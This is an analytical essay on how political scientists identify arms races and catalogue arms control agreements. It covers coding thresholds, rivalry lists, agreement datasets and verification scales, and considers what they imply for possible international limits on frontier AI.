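# How often arms races end in arms control: the datasets, the explanations, and what they imply for limits on AI

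## What arms control is and what it means to call it rare

An arms race is a period in which two rival states compete by building up military strength unusually fast. Arms control is cooperation between rival states, or states that might become enemies, to restrain their weapons, forces or military behaviour. Britain and Germany signed no treaty to limit the battleships they raced to build before the First World War, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed several to limit the nuclear missiles they raced to build during the Cold War. Political scientists who have collected many such histories tend to conclude that arms control is rare. That conclusion bears on whether rival governments could agree to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems.

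Arms races usually grow out of a strategic rivalry, in which two states see each other as threatening competitors and enemies. A rivalry may last for decades but include only a few years of racing, so counts of rivalries and races will differ.

### What the term covers

Most writers take their definition of arms control from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. The political scientist Jane Vaynman points out in *Enemies in Agreement* that they defined arms control by its goals and left the content of agreements open. Their definition covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, limit the damage if war comes, or lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. This includes limits on the number or type of weapons, on where states station or move their forces, and on how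 they use their weapons, as well as steps that reduce the danger of accidental war or the fear of surprise attack.

In practice, arms control covers a wide range of measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, a guide for students, includes both SALT I, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement that froze missile launchers, and the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which banned exploding bullets among other things. Demilitarised zones between armies and hotlines between capitals also count as arms control.

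Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as a branch of military strategy. They wrote that a state's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", because both sides want to avoid an unwanted war and hold down the cost of competing (reprinted by Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Arms control therefore need not mean fewer arms, as *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, states directly. Henry Kissinger, in another definition Krepon collected, went further and made stability the primary goal, with both sides seeking retaliatory forces that the other could not destroy. Two states could pursue that goal together and end up spending more.

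The definition does require a second party. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, though one state may disarm a little in the hope that its rival will follow.

It is less clear whether the two parties need to write anything down. Robert Bowie's definition from the same period covers "any agreement among several powers" to regulate some aspect of their military capability. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), Schelling and Halperin's logic extends to less formal cooperative measures as well as legally binding agreements. Vaynman studies only written agreements, but defines arms control broadly within that limit. She includes the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of 1918 imposed on Germany, and treaties between states that get on fairly well, since an ally may later become an enemy. In what follows, an arms control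 agreement is a written commitment between actual or potential enemies, and tacit restraint means mutual limits that rivals keep without a written commitment.

### Why rarity is a puzzle

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, which is 2.5% of world output and the highest figure it has recorded. Arms control could not save all of this, because part of it pays for wars already under way (Ukraine spent an estimated 40% of its GDP on its military) and much of the rest has little to do with any arms race. But if even a modest fraction goes on matching a rival who is spending for the same reason, both sides would gain by stopping together.

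The argument that rival states ought to be able to agree to limit their arms comes from the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that states have no authority above them to enforce rules, and that this can leave all of them worse off than necessary. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thought this incomplete because the lack of an enforcer explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why two states that both know fighting is costly fail to find a settlement they both prefer.

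Fearon showed that such settlements exist under quite weak assumptions. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and x is the share that A ends up with, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and the war inflicts losses of a on A and b on B. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any settlement in which x is greater than p − a, and B prefers any settlement in which x is less than p + b. The bargaining range between those two values has width a + b, the combined losses from the war, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

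He gave an example in which two players bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each player $20 and give each an even chance of winning the full $100, so war is worth $30 to each. Both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30 than they would be fighting.

The result assumes that the states recognise some true probability of victory, do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and can divide what is at stake. Fearon doubted that the last assumption often fails, since states can usually pay each other or add other issues to the deal. He concluded that rational states fail to reach the bargain mainly either because they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to keeping the bargain.

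Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, extend the puzzle from war to arming. A state arms to improve how it would do in a war, which lets it demand more without fighting. In principle, its rival could concede the same gain in advance, and both would avoid the expense of arming.

Fearon's $100 can illustrate this too. Suppose A and B would split it evenly as things stand, but B could spend $10 on weapons and then extract $65. After paying for the weapons, B would have $55 and A would have $35. If A instead offers B $60 on condition that B does not arm, A keeps $40 and both are $5 better off. If both states would arm and their efforts would cancel out, each would spend $10 and still have the same even split.

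Coe and Vaynman find arming more puzzling than war, because wars are rare and arming happens everywhere. B might take the $60 and arm in secret, but Coe and Vaynman answer that B could let A's inspectors in to check. They argue that such deals usually fail because the inspectors might learn about B's other military secrets, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

The more both sides stand to gain from arms control, the more puzzling its rarity is, and not all scholars think the gains are large. Vaynman acknowledges the view that states will always seek security through military advantage or strong defences, and that treaties mostly record what powerful states already wanted. She assumes that gains exist and does not try to prove it.

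Fearon's later models also reduce what states can gain from arms control. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), two states can cut back their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. An earlier draft, *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), shows how a race can end without a war or an agreement. Two identical states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many units as the defender. Unless the expected cost of building leads them to fight at the outset, they build until neither could reach that ratio by adding one unit while the other added none. Each state stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1), which is one if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, three if it needs 1.5 to one, and eleven if it needs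 1.1 to one.

In this model, both states would be richer if neither had built arms. But if neither had any, a single unit built in secret would be enough for conquest, so the cheapest position is also the most dangerous. A race that stops at a stable level produces no treaty, and it is debatable whether to count it as a failure of arms control or as a case where the two sides no longer needed any.

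### Rare compared with what

Arms control is rare if states reach agreements in only a small fraction of the cases where they could. Writers on the subject often give only the number of agreements. Vaynman, for instance, counts about 225 since 1713, but whether that is few depends on how many chances to agree there were.

For the numerator, a researcher can count every written agreement, only legally binding treaties, or all the limits that rivals kept, whether or not they signed anything. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in *World Politics*, examines unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as strategies for slowing a race. Only negotiation is likely to produce a signed text. Counting the limits that rivals kept would include successful tacit bargains and exclude treaties that one side broke.

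The choice of denominator makes a larger difference. The most natural one is the number of arms races. Another is the number of attempts, meaning documented proposals or negotiations. Dividing by attempts shows how often states succeed once they try, but it leaves out rivals who never tried.

Statistical studies commonly use the dyad, which is a pair of states, or the dyad-year, which is one pair observed in one year. France and Germany make one dyad, and their relations from 1920 to 1929 make ten dyad-years. The unit is convenient because it gives quiet years the same weight as eventful ones, but it produces very large numbers. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has 191 members according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and 191 states form 18,145 pairs. A researcher who counts dyads could count that one treaty 18,145 times, mostly for pairs of states that have never threatened each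 other. Leaving such treaties out creates the opposite distortion, because almost any event looks extremely rare when the denominator includes every year of relations between pairs like Norway and Paraguay. Restricting the count to rivals removes most of this distortion, but the researcher must then decide which states are rivals.

Military spending is another possible denominator. Coe and Vaynman report that the three settings they study (Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's inflation-adjusted military spending over two centuries. Because this figure measures spending, a few enormous races dominate it. It is also not a failure rate, since rivals in two of those settings did reach some agreements.

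The Anglo-German naval race shows how much these choices can change the result, even in a well-documented case. Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) begins with the German Navy Bill of 1898 but finds that German building became a primary factor in British decisions only after the bills of 1906 and 1908. A coder who requires both sides to be reacting to each other might therefore date the start of the race ten years later.

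The attempts are harder to count. Woodward (1935) devotes eight chapters to successive approaches between London and Berlin: two on the negotiations of 1909, two on a British proposal to exchange information, one on the visit of the British war minister Richard Haldane to Berlin in 1912, one on the last efforts at a political agreement, and two on the "naval holiday", a pause in shipbuilding that Winston Churchill proposed as head of the Admiralty. A coder could count each chapter as an attempt and get eight, or could just as well get four by grouping the chapters by proposal and treating the political talks as a continuation of Haldane's visit.

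Some proposals may not deserve to count. Bönker regards the talk of naval holidays as purely propaganda, but the International Churchill Society (2015) quotes the German ambassador in London as reporting that Churchill meant the proposal seriously.

Even the outcome of the Anglo-German naval race is uncertain. *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (Maurer, 1997) treats the race as a failure to reach a naval deal. Maurer's earlier study of its last stage, *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914* (1992), describes something closer to success. According to that study, decision makers in both countries concluded after 1912 that they benefited from holding back their battleship programmes so long as the other did, and they reached an informal understanding. The two accounts are compatible because there was some restraint without a formal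 agreement.

The table applies the rival rules to this one race, taking 1913 and 1914 as the years of restraint.

| Denominator | Written agreements only | Informal restraint also counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Attempts | 0 of 4, or 0 of 8 | Depends on which talks get the credit |
| Dyad-years, 1898–1914 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Dyad-years, 1908–1914 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

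Although every entry in the column is zero, this race adds one, four or seventeen failures when a researcher pools it with others, and it lowers the average accordingly.

Forecasters also have to choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases they judge comparable. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Someone estimating the chance that the United States and China will agree to limit frontier AI could use all strategic rivals, only great powers already in an arms race, or only rivals facing a new technology whose military value is still unknown. Each class has its own base rate, and the narrower ones contain so few cases that including or excluding one doubtful case, such as the Anglo-German race, can noticeably change the rate.

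A base rate also requires every success in the numerator to belong to a case in the denominator. Dividing all known agreements by all known races breaks that rule, because many agreements arose outside any race, such as the terms victors impose on a defeated enemy, and one long race can produce several agreements. The ratio could therefore in principle exceed one.

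## How arms races are identified and counted

Counting agreements per arms race requires a list of arms races. Political scientists have compiled several, but mainly to find out whether arms races lead to war. They chose which states and years to look at with that question in mind, and anyone who uses the lists to study arms control inherits those choices.

Most statistical studies identify arms races in the same way. Researchers choose a set of dyads (pairs of states), such as every pair of major powers, and collect each state's yearly military spending and number of military personnel. These figures usually come from the Correlates of War data sets, an academic collection that goes back to 1816. Researchers then set a growth threshold and a minimum duration, and look for periods in which both states in a dyad met them. Finally, they decide whether to count every such dyad or only those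 in which the states already saw each other as rivals.

Spending figures can show that two states armed quickly in the same years, which is a mutual military buildup, but not that either state was reacting to the other. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2023), in *Breaking the Stalemate in the Study of the Relationship of Mutual Military*, argue that every arms race is a mutual buildup but many mutual buildups are not arms races, and that only historical research into motives can tell them apart.

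### The main coding rules

The political scientist Samuel Huntington picked his cases by hand. His 1958 study, republished in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims and mutual fears. He distinguished races in the quantity of weapons from races in their quality. His definition covers most of what people mean by an arms race, but it sets no threshold, so two careful readers could use it to produce different lists of arms races.

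Lewis Fry Richardson, a mathematician and pacifist, had already put the idea of competition into equations. If x and y are the arms levels of two states, his model is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms, a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it, and g and h stand for grievances that would lead it to arm anyway. The two states' arms levels settle down if kl is smaller than ab, but if kl is larger, each increase provokes a bigger one and the race can accelerate without limit.

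In an early statistical test, Michael Wallace (1979) fitted curves to both sides' spending before a dispute and combined the results into a single index. Critics could not reproduce the index and pointed out that it could register a race when only one of the two states was arming quickly.

Paul Diehl replaced the index with a fixed threshold of 8% growth a year, which both states had to reach. Studies that follow Diehl often use a period of three years, over which 8% annual growth raises spending by 26%. The reason for choosing 8% is unclear. According to Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2024), in *From Arming to Fighting*, the figure comes from Diehl's dissertation on major powers between 1816 and 1980, which is no longer available to the public, and it may not suit other states. They also found no theoretical reason for using three years.

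Michael Horn's 1987 dissertation, *Arms races and the international system*, compared each state with its own past. Horn counted a race if a state's spending grew faster on average in the years before a dispute than over the whole period from 1816 to 1980, and if growth was faster in the second half of those pre-dispute years than in the first. The second condition captures the acceleration in Richardson's unstable case. Horn's test and Diehl's can easily give different results. Two states that both raise spending by a steady 10% a year pass Diehl's test but fail Horn's, because their growth does not speed up. If two states instead have long-run growth of 3% and move to 4% and then 5%, only Horn's test counts them as racing.

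Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) applied both measures to several collections of disputes to see how much of the field's disagreement came from the coding. Nearly all of this work covered major powers until Sample's *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002) extended it to minor states.

These studies all started from a dispute and looked backwards for an arms race. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) objected in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* that this made it impossible to test whether arming deters conflict, since deterrence had already failed in every case. It is also a problem for studying arms control, because a race between two rivals who signed an agreement before any dispute broke out would never enter the data.

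Gibler and colleagues therefore looked for races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Steven Miller (2025) sets out their rule in *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*. Each rival must increase its military spending or personnel by at least 8% every year for at least three years. The historical evidence must also largely support the view that the two were arming against each other, rather than building up at the same time by coincidence or because of other priorities.

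The rule produced a list of 71 arms races. The machine-readable copy, peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*, lists the two states and the first and last year of each race. It has no column for how the race ended, so researchers have to find out separately which races ended in an agreement.

Miller rebuilt the list with newer data and disagreed with some of the entries. One was a race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944, when the two countries were already at war and mobilising to fight it. Another was a race between Somalia and Ethiopia in the 1970s, because Somalia mobilised in only one year, 1974, according to the data. Miller also ended several races at the outbreak of the First World War, a rule he calls ad hoc, and often added a year where one side had started earlier or stopped later than the other. These corrections are sensible, but they show that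 applying a seemingly mechanical rule still takes a lot of judgement. The China–Japan case also matters for a base rate, because nobody would expect two states to sign an arms control agreement while at war with each other.

### Which states count as rivals

The 2005 list depends on the political scientist William Thompson's earlier list of about 174 strategic rivalries since 1816. Thompson identified them by reading diplomatic and political history for evidence of how each state's leaders saw the other. The 71 races could have come from at most 71 of these rivalries, so at least about 100 rivalries never produced a race.

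The other common approach, which Diehl and Gary Goertz developed, identifies rivals by how many militarised disputes two states have, meaning disputes in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Other researchers can repeat this count more easily than Thompson's reading of history. However, as Nioutsikos and colleagues point out, researchers who use disputes to define rivalry cannot then use rivalry to explain the disputes.

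The two methods date the same relationship differently. Thompson's approach dates one rivalry between Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later Turkey) from 1827 to 1930 and another from 1955 to the present. The dispute-based approach dates them from 1866 to 1925 and from 1957 to the present. Between the two initial start dates, 1827 and 1866, Greeks saw the Ottoman Empire as the enemy, but their governments were reluctant to pursue a military policy against it.

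Thompson's approach has a clear advantage for studying arms control because it includes pairs of states that deeply mistrusted each other but never used force. The *CBM Dataset Manual* prefers it for this reason. Some of those pairs may have avoided force partly because they negotiated. A list based on disputes would omit them, making cooperation between rivals look rarer than it was.

### One pair of states under two rules

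The case of Greece and Turkey shows how much the choice of rule matters. Nioutsikos and colleagues argue that states in a severe rivalry get used to high military spending, so it takes a larger increase to alarm the other side. They therefore divide the pair's history into periods by the intensity of the rivalry and calculate each state's average yearly growth in military spending for each period. In one version of their rule, a three-year span counts as a mutual buildup if growth was above average for both states in at least two of the years.

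The averages for spending per soldier from 1957 to 2016 are 7% for Greece and 7.7% for Turkey. From 1866 to 1924, they are 32% for Greece and 18% for the Ottoman Empire. The table applies these averages and the 2005 growth test to invented yearly figures. It assumes that neither army changes in size, so total spending and spending per soldier grow at the same rate.

| Invented yearly growth | 2005 growth test (8% every year) | 2023 rule (above the period's average in most years) |
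| --- | --- | --- |
| After 1957: Greece 12%, 2%, 15%; Turkey 10%, 9%, 14% | Fails, because Greece grew by only 2% in the second year | Buildup, because both were above average in two years out of three |
| Before 1925: Greece 20%, 20%, 20%; Ottoman Empire 20%, 20%, 20% | Passes | No buildup, because Greece never exceeded 32% |

In the first case, Greek spending rises by 31% in total and Turkish spending by 37%. In the second, both rise by 73%. Under the 2023 rule, only the first case counts as a buildup, even though its increase was much smaller. This may be reasonable if people had become used to rapid growth before 1925. But that period also included several wars, and wartime spending raises the average that a later peacetime race must exceed.

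Published findings on the real data differ just as widely. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found no mutual buildup at any point in the two countries' history. Sample found one in 1975–1978 that might have been an arms race, as did Gibler and colleagues. Using total spending and three-year blocks, Nioutsikos and colleagues found three after 1957, in 1965–1979, 1986–1992 and 2004–2007. Using spending per soldier, they found two longer ones, in 1966–1981 and 1987–2009. The number of years of mutual buildup in the sixty years from 1957 to 2016 is therefore 0, 4, 26 or 39, depending on the rule used.

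Economists have tested versions of Richardson's model on these two countries' budgets to see whether they were reacting to each other. In a brief survey, Nioutsikos and colleagues list eight studies that found signs of competitive arming and six that did not.

### Whether arms races lead to war

In Wallace's data, 82% of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 4% of the others. This large difference started a long argument. The table gives his figures beside three later sets. The first three rows cover disputes, and Miller's row covers confrontations, a newer and broader collection of clashes between strategic rivals.

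| Study | Became wars after a race or buildup | Became wars without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997), using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Much of Wallace's support came from the two world wars, which he split into separate wars between pairs of states, so one general war could count many times as support for his hypothesis. When Diehl changed the measure and the sample, the difference Wallace had found shrank so much that it could easily have been due to chance. Sample's larger set of disputes again showed a clear difference, though a far smaller one than Wallace's.

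Miller's re-analysis counts a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people by the lowest estimate, and its result is close to Sample's. Miller's test of statistical significance treats all 2,324 confrontations as independent, although many involve the same rivals and several may follow the same buildup, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The connection between buildups and war is also loose, since four out of five confrontations that followed a buildup stopped short of war, and 180 of the 200 wars had no buildup before them.

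These findings don't establish that arming caused the wars, because hostility could lead states both to arm and to fight. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues used a model that separates the outbreak of disputes from their escalation, and still found that arms races were associated with more of both. Sample, however, found the association among major powers only before 1945. Nioutsikos and colleagues (2024) found that the association between Greek and Turkish buildups and new disputes was no longer statistically significant after controlling for factors such as alliances and earlier disputes.

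Disputes between states that have been arming against each other are probably more likely to become wars, at least in some periods, partly because of the hostility that made them arm. If so, a list of arms races is a list of unusually hostile relationships, and a low rate of agreements per race would partly reflect how hostile the states already were.

### What the spending rules miss

Two states can race quickly in one type of weapon while their total military budgets grow slowly. Suppose a state spends 20% of its military budget on its navy, raises naval spending by 25% a year for three years and keeps the rest of the budget constant. Naval spending almost doubles, but the total grows by only 5%, 6% and 7%. If its rival does the same, neither state reaches the 8% threshold in any year. If the two states pay for their ships by cutting their armies, their total budgets may not grow at all.

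Greece and the Ottoman Empire had a race like this just before the First World War. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece also ordered ships, but they would arrive later. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and his chief of staff began to consider attacking before the Ottoman ships were ready. Greece had not attacked when the First World War began and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

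By Huntington's definition this was plainly an arms race, and it nearly caused a war. Yet earlier statistical studies found hardly any sign of racing between the two countries in this period. Of the versions of the 2023 rule that require above-average growth, only the one that uses total spending and five-year blocks finds a buildup at about the right time, in 1910–1913. A looser version, which accepts growth of any size as long as it continues in both states, finds one in 1909–1913.

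Races in quality are harder still to detect, because a better weapon need not cost more than the one it replaces. Nioutsikos and colleagues use spending per soldier as a rough measure of quality, which they take to reflect training and equipment. But spending per soldier also rises when a state cuts troops without cutting its budget. Measures of military budgets also cannot detect a race that private companies fund, which is one difficulty in applying these rules to frontier AI.

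Military spending figures are often poor. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement error threaten existing findings, and their Global Military Spending Dataset combines many sources to estimate the missing values. Older datasets also contradict each other and use different currencies and methods of calculation, as ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* explains. Such errors distort growth rates more than levels, because one wrong figure affects the growth rates of two successive years.

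In an otherwise careful study, Nioutsikos and colleagues report that Turkish spending per soldier changed by an average of −77% a year between 1931 and 1956. At that rate, only about 1% of the original spending would be left after three years, so either the underlying series or the calculation must contain an error. The error matters because they use this average as the threshold for deciding which Turkish increases count as unusual.

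Rules that identify arms races by pairs of states (dyads) also handle races among several states badly. If two alliances of three states race against each other, there are nine pairs of opponents, so a dataset could record nine races where a historian would see one. It could then count a single failure to agree on limits nine times. Miller's notes refer to "the various World War 1 arms races", so this problem affects the 2005 list.

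The opposite difficulty arises when a state arms against a third country. Greece faced Bulgaria and Italy as well as the Ottoman Empire, which also faced Russia. Greece and Turkey both built up their forces between 1933 and 1938, but they had settled their differences in 1930 and were responding to the wider crisis in Europe. They had no militarised disputes with each other between 1931 and 1956. A rule based on growth alone would count this as an arms race that did not end in an arms control agreement.

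Historians can sometimes tell which rival a state was arming against from the weapons it bought, but not from its total military spending. Greece's large warships were of little use against Bulgaria, so historians can be fairly confident that Greece bought them with the Ottoman navy in mind.

### What the arms technology data could add

A new dataset may help identify arms races in quality. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each state first used each of 29 weapons technologies between 1816 and 2023, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. It draws on about 500 sources, and only 0.4% of the entries are missing. The published version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles, which the 2025 draft left out.

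The dataset codes each technology as not yet in use, in use, or superseded by something better of the same kind. From this, Hariri and Wingender calculate how long a state took to adopt a weapon after the first state did. For example, in 1898 France adopted artillery with a mechanism to absorb recoil, and Germany followed in 1904, a lag of six years.

They then examined five factors that might lead states to adopt a weapon sooner: being at war within ten years of its first appearance, having a neighbour that adopted it within that time, wealth, military and industrial resources, and democracy. Taken alone, each factor was associated with adoption four to seven years earlier. When they allowed for fixed differences between countries, only war and adoption by a neighbour remained statistically significant.

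The result about neighbours is what one would expect if states react to each other's weapons, but it doesn't prove that they do, since neighbours may also buy from the same suppliers or face the same enemy. A researcher could combine the adoption dates with Thompson's list of rivalries and look for periods in which two rivals adopted new weapons in quick succession. That would identify some races that don't show up in the budgets. Nobody has yet turned the data into a list of arms races, and anyone who does will have to decide how close together the adoptions must be, a cutoff as open to dispute as the 8% threshold.

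The data also have two large gaps. They record whether a state had a weapon but not how many, so a state with a few machine guns looks the same as one with thousands. They therefore can't be used to study races in numbers, including the later stages of a race, when both sides already have the weapon and are building more of it. Hariri and Wingender also excluded naval weapons because they considered them irrelevant to landlocked countries. The battleship races between Britain and Germany and between Greece and the Ottoman Empire would therefore be as hard to find in their draft dataset as in the spending figures.

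## How concluded agreements are collected and coded

Agreements are easier to list than arms races because most of them leave a signed, dated text. Yet the two main catalogues differ widely in size. Vaynman's has about 225 agreements since 1713, while AMC Data, a collection at Uppsala University in Sweden, has 128 since 1817. States probably made few such agreements between 1713 and 1817, so most of the difference probably comes from what the compilers counted as arms control and what they counted as a separate agreement.

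### Finding the texts and deciding what is one agreement

Compilers often start from the UN Treaty Series, in which the United Nations publishes the agreements its members register. In *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues used it as their main source for a collection at Tübingen University. Their collection starts with agreements from 1945, partly because they consider the series complete and reliable only from then on. Compilers have to look elsewhere for older or unregistered agreements. Vaynman combined the UN series with the work of Jozef Goldblat, who wrote standard reference books on arms control.

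Governments and institutes also publish lists of agreements, which are a useful check, though none was meant for counting. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2019) sorts agreements by whether all states, the states of one region, or only two states may join. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue for the US Congress, presents arms control as a tool of American strategy and includes informal arrangements. A compiler who relied on it would probably learn more about Washington and Moscow than about rivals in South America.

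Some lists also include agreements that never took effect or were never signed. *Arms Control Agreements*, an online list from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), has entries for START I, II, III and IV, successive efforts to cut US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Only START I took effect. The two governments also signed START II, but they never signed a START III or IV.

START II also raises the question of when an agreement counts as concluded. Governments normally sign a treaty and later ratify it, which makes it legally binding on them. Washington and Moscow signed SALT I, SALT II, START I, START II and New START, but SALT II and START II never entered into force. A compiler would therefore count five successes by signature but three by entry into force. Neither rule is clearly better, since both sides largely kept to SALT II for several years without ratifying it. Kreps,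 in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, records both dates, so users of that dataset can choose.

Bernauer and colleagues use the date of signature, which they regard as a state's first clear commitment. Any other date would have required them to study how each country's law makes treaties binding. Using signature also includes agreements that governments never meant to ratify. Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, point out that negotiators made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political agreement so that it would not need US Senate approval. A dataset limited to ratified agreements would omit the deal, although it had some of the most thorough inspections of any agreement.

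Compilers must next decide what counts as one agreement. SALT I refers to two texts that the superpowers signed on the same day in 1972, an interim agreement that froze missile launchers and a treaty that limited missile defences. The *Table of Arms Control, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Instruments and Regimes*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists the interim agreement on its own line. The Federation of American Scientists puts the superpowers' 1963 hotline agreement and the 1971 and 1984 agreements to improve it under one heading. A compiler could therefore count SALT I and the hotline as anything from two to five agreements. Conventions with protocols raise the same problem. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has five protocols, on subjects such as booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so it could count as one agreement or six.

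In the Tübingen data, a new treaty either replaces an older one or counts as a separate measure. But members of an international organisation can take on new duties without founding a new body, so Bernauer and colleagues kept each organisation as one measure and raised its score when its powers grew. They raised the score once for 12 of their 55 organisations, and twice for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

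### The Adversarial Agreements Dataset

Vaynman built the Adversarial Agreements Dataset to study when enemies sign agreements and how much monitoring they accept. It covers any written military restraint between actual or potential enemies, whether in a full treaty or in a political or military agreement.

The earliest agreement is the Treaty of Utrecht of 1713, which required France to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk. Many of the others also have little to do with limiting the number of weapons. Treaties that end wars qualify, and so do demilitarised zones such as the one between the two Koreas. Vaynman also discusses the Karlstad Convention of 1905, in which Norway and Sweden agreed on a neutral zone along their border as they dissolved their union. By this broad standard, arms control agreements are only somewhat more common than wars between states.

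Vaynman compiled an earlier version of the dataset, covering 1816 to 2007, for a 2014 doctoral dissertation. The Correlates of War data also begin in 1816, which presumably made it easier to match agreements with information about the states that signed them. The book's version adds the preceding century, which includes Utrecht, but researchers have no comparable list of arms races for those years.

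Vaynman's most useful addition is a code for what each agreement requires states to reveal. The lowest category is agreements with no provisions for information. Low-level provisions require states to report on themselves or notify each other of certain activities, while high-level provisions let others observe or inspect. In the 1999 Lahore Declaration, India and Pakistan agreed to warn each other of missile tests, which is a low-level provision. The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, let each side inspect the other's bases, which is a high-level provision.

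The scale roughly follows cost. Reports are cheap, while frequent inspections and permanently installed equipment are expensive and may expose a state's weaknesses. But the scale describes what an agreement's text provides for, which can differ from what states later do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires neither reports nor inspections, but in 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year. A coder who reads only the original treaty will miss this.

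A catalogue of agreements contains only successes, so for the statistical analysis Vaynman rearranged the data into pairs of states and included cases where a pair signed nothing. Success again means signing an agreement, even one without monitoring, so it is important to distinguish a zero for no agreement from a zero for no monitoring.

### AMC Data

A group at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament produces AMC Data under Magnus Öberg, who also directs Uppsala's data programme on armed conflict. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the aim as classifying the contents of agreements in enough detail to compare them and find trends. The group released the first version of the dataset in June 2024 and a larger second version in June 2025, and published an encyclopedia of the agreements in 2026.

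The collection covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons, despite the centre's name. It includes the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates sales of conventional arms and has little to do with restraint between rivals. It also appears to include commitments that one state made alone, since Schwab had to filter out unilateral agreements before analysing the collection in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*. A count of agreements between rivals would need to exclude both.

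The data come in several linked files, six in the second version. Uppsala University's report on the centre's work in 2024 lists separate files for the weapons and facilities that an agreement covers, consultation between the parties, "demonstrated compliance" and "verified compliance". This design is sensible because one agreement can restrict several weapons and set up several forms of inspection. However, a user who counts rows to find the number of agreements may be counting weapons or inspection systems instead.

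*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements by level of oversight and finds that nearly 40%, or about 50 agreements, have none. A heading in the paper applies this figure to regulated weapons, but the analysis supports it only for agreements.

The coding scheme has four levels. Under verified compliance, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. Under demonstrated compliance, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Under consultation, states can raise concerns but have no binding way to resolve them. Agreements at the lowest level have none of these provisions.

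Agreements between the superpowers are hard to code. Tefera and colleagues name SALT, the INF Treaty and START among the achievements of an era of independent inspection. Yet SALT I had no inspectors, since each side watched the other with its own satellites and took complaints to a joint commission. The INF Treaty and START had inspectors, but they were officials of the rival government. None of the three qualifies as verified if verification requires an independent body, and only the INF Treaty and START qualify if a rival's inspectors are enough. Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. A stricter definition might change these figures, but the drop is large enough that it would probably remain. The counts also cover only new agreements, so they leave out continuing inspections under older ones, such as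 the Chemical Weapons Convention from the 1990s.

Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure verification more finely, using 31 of the agreements. They scored each on six features:

- how many verification mechanisms it has
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
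- whether it provides for national technical means, such as satellites
- how many phases of a weapon's life it covers

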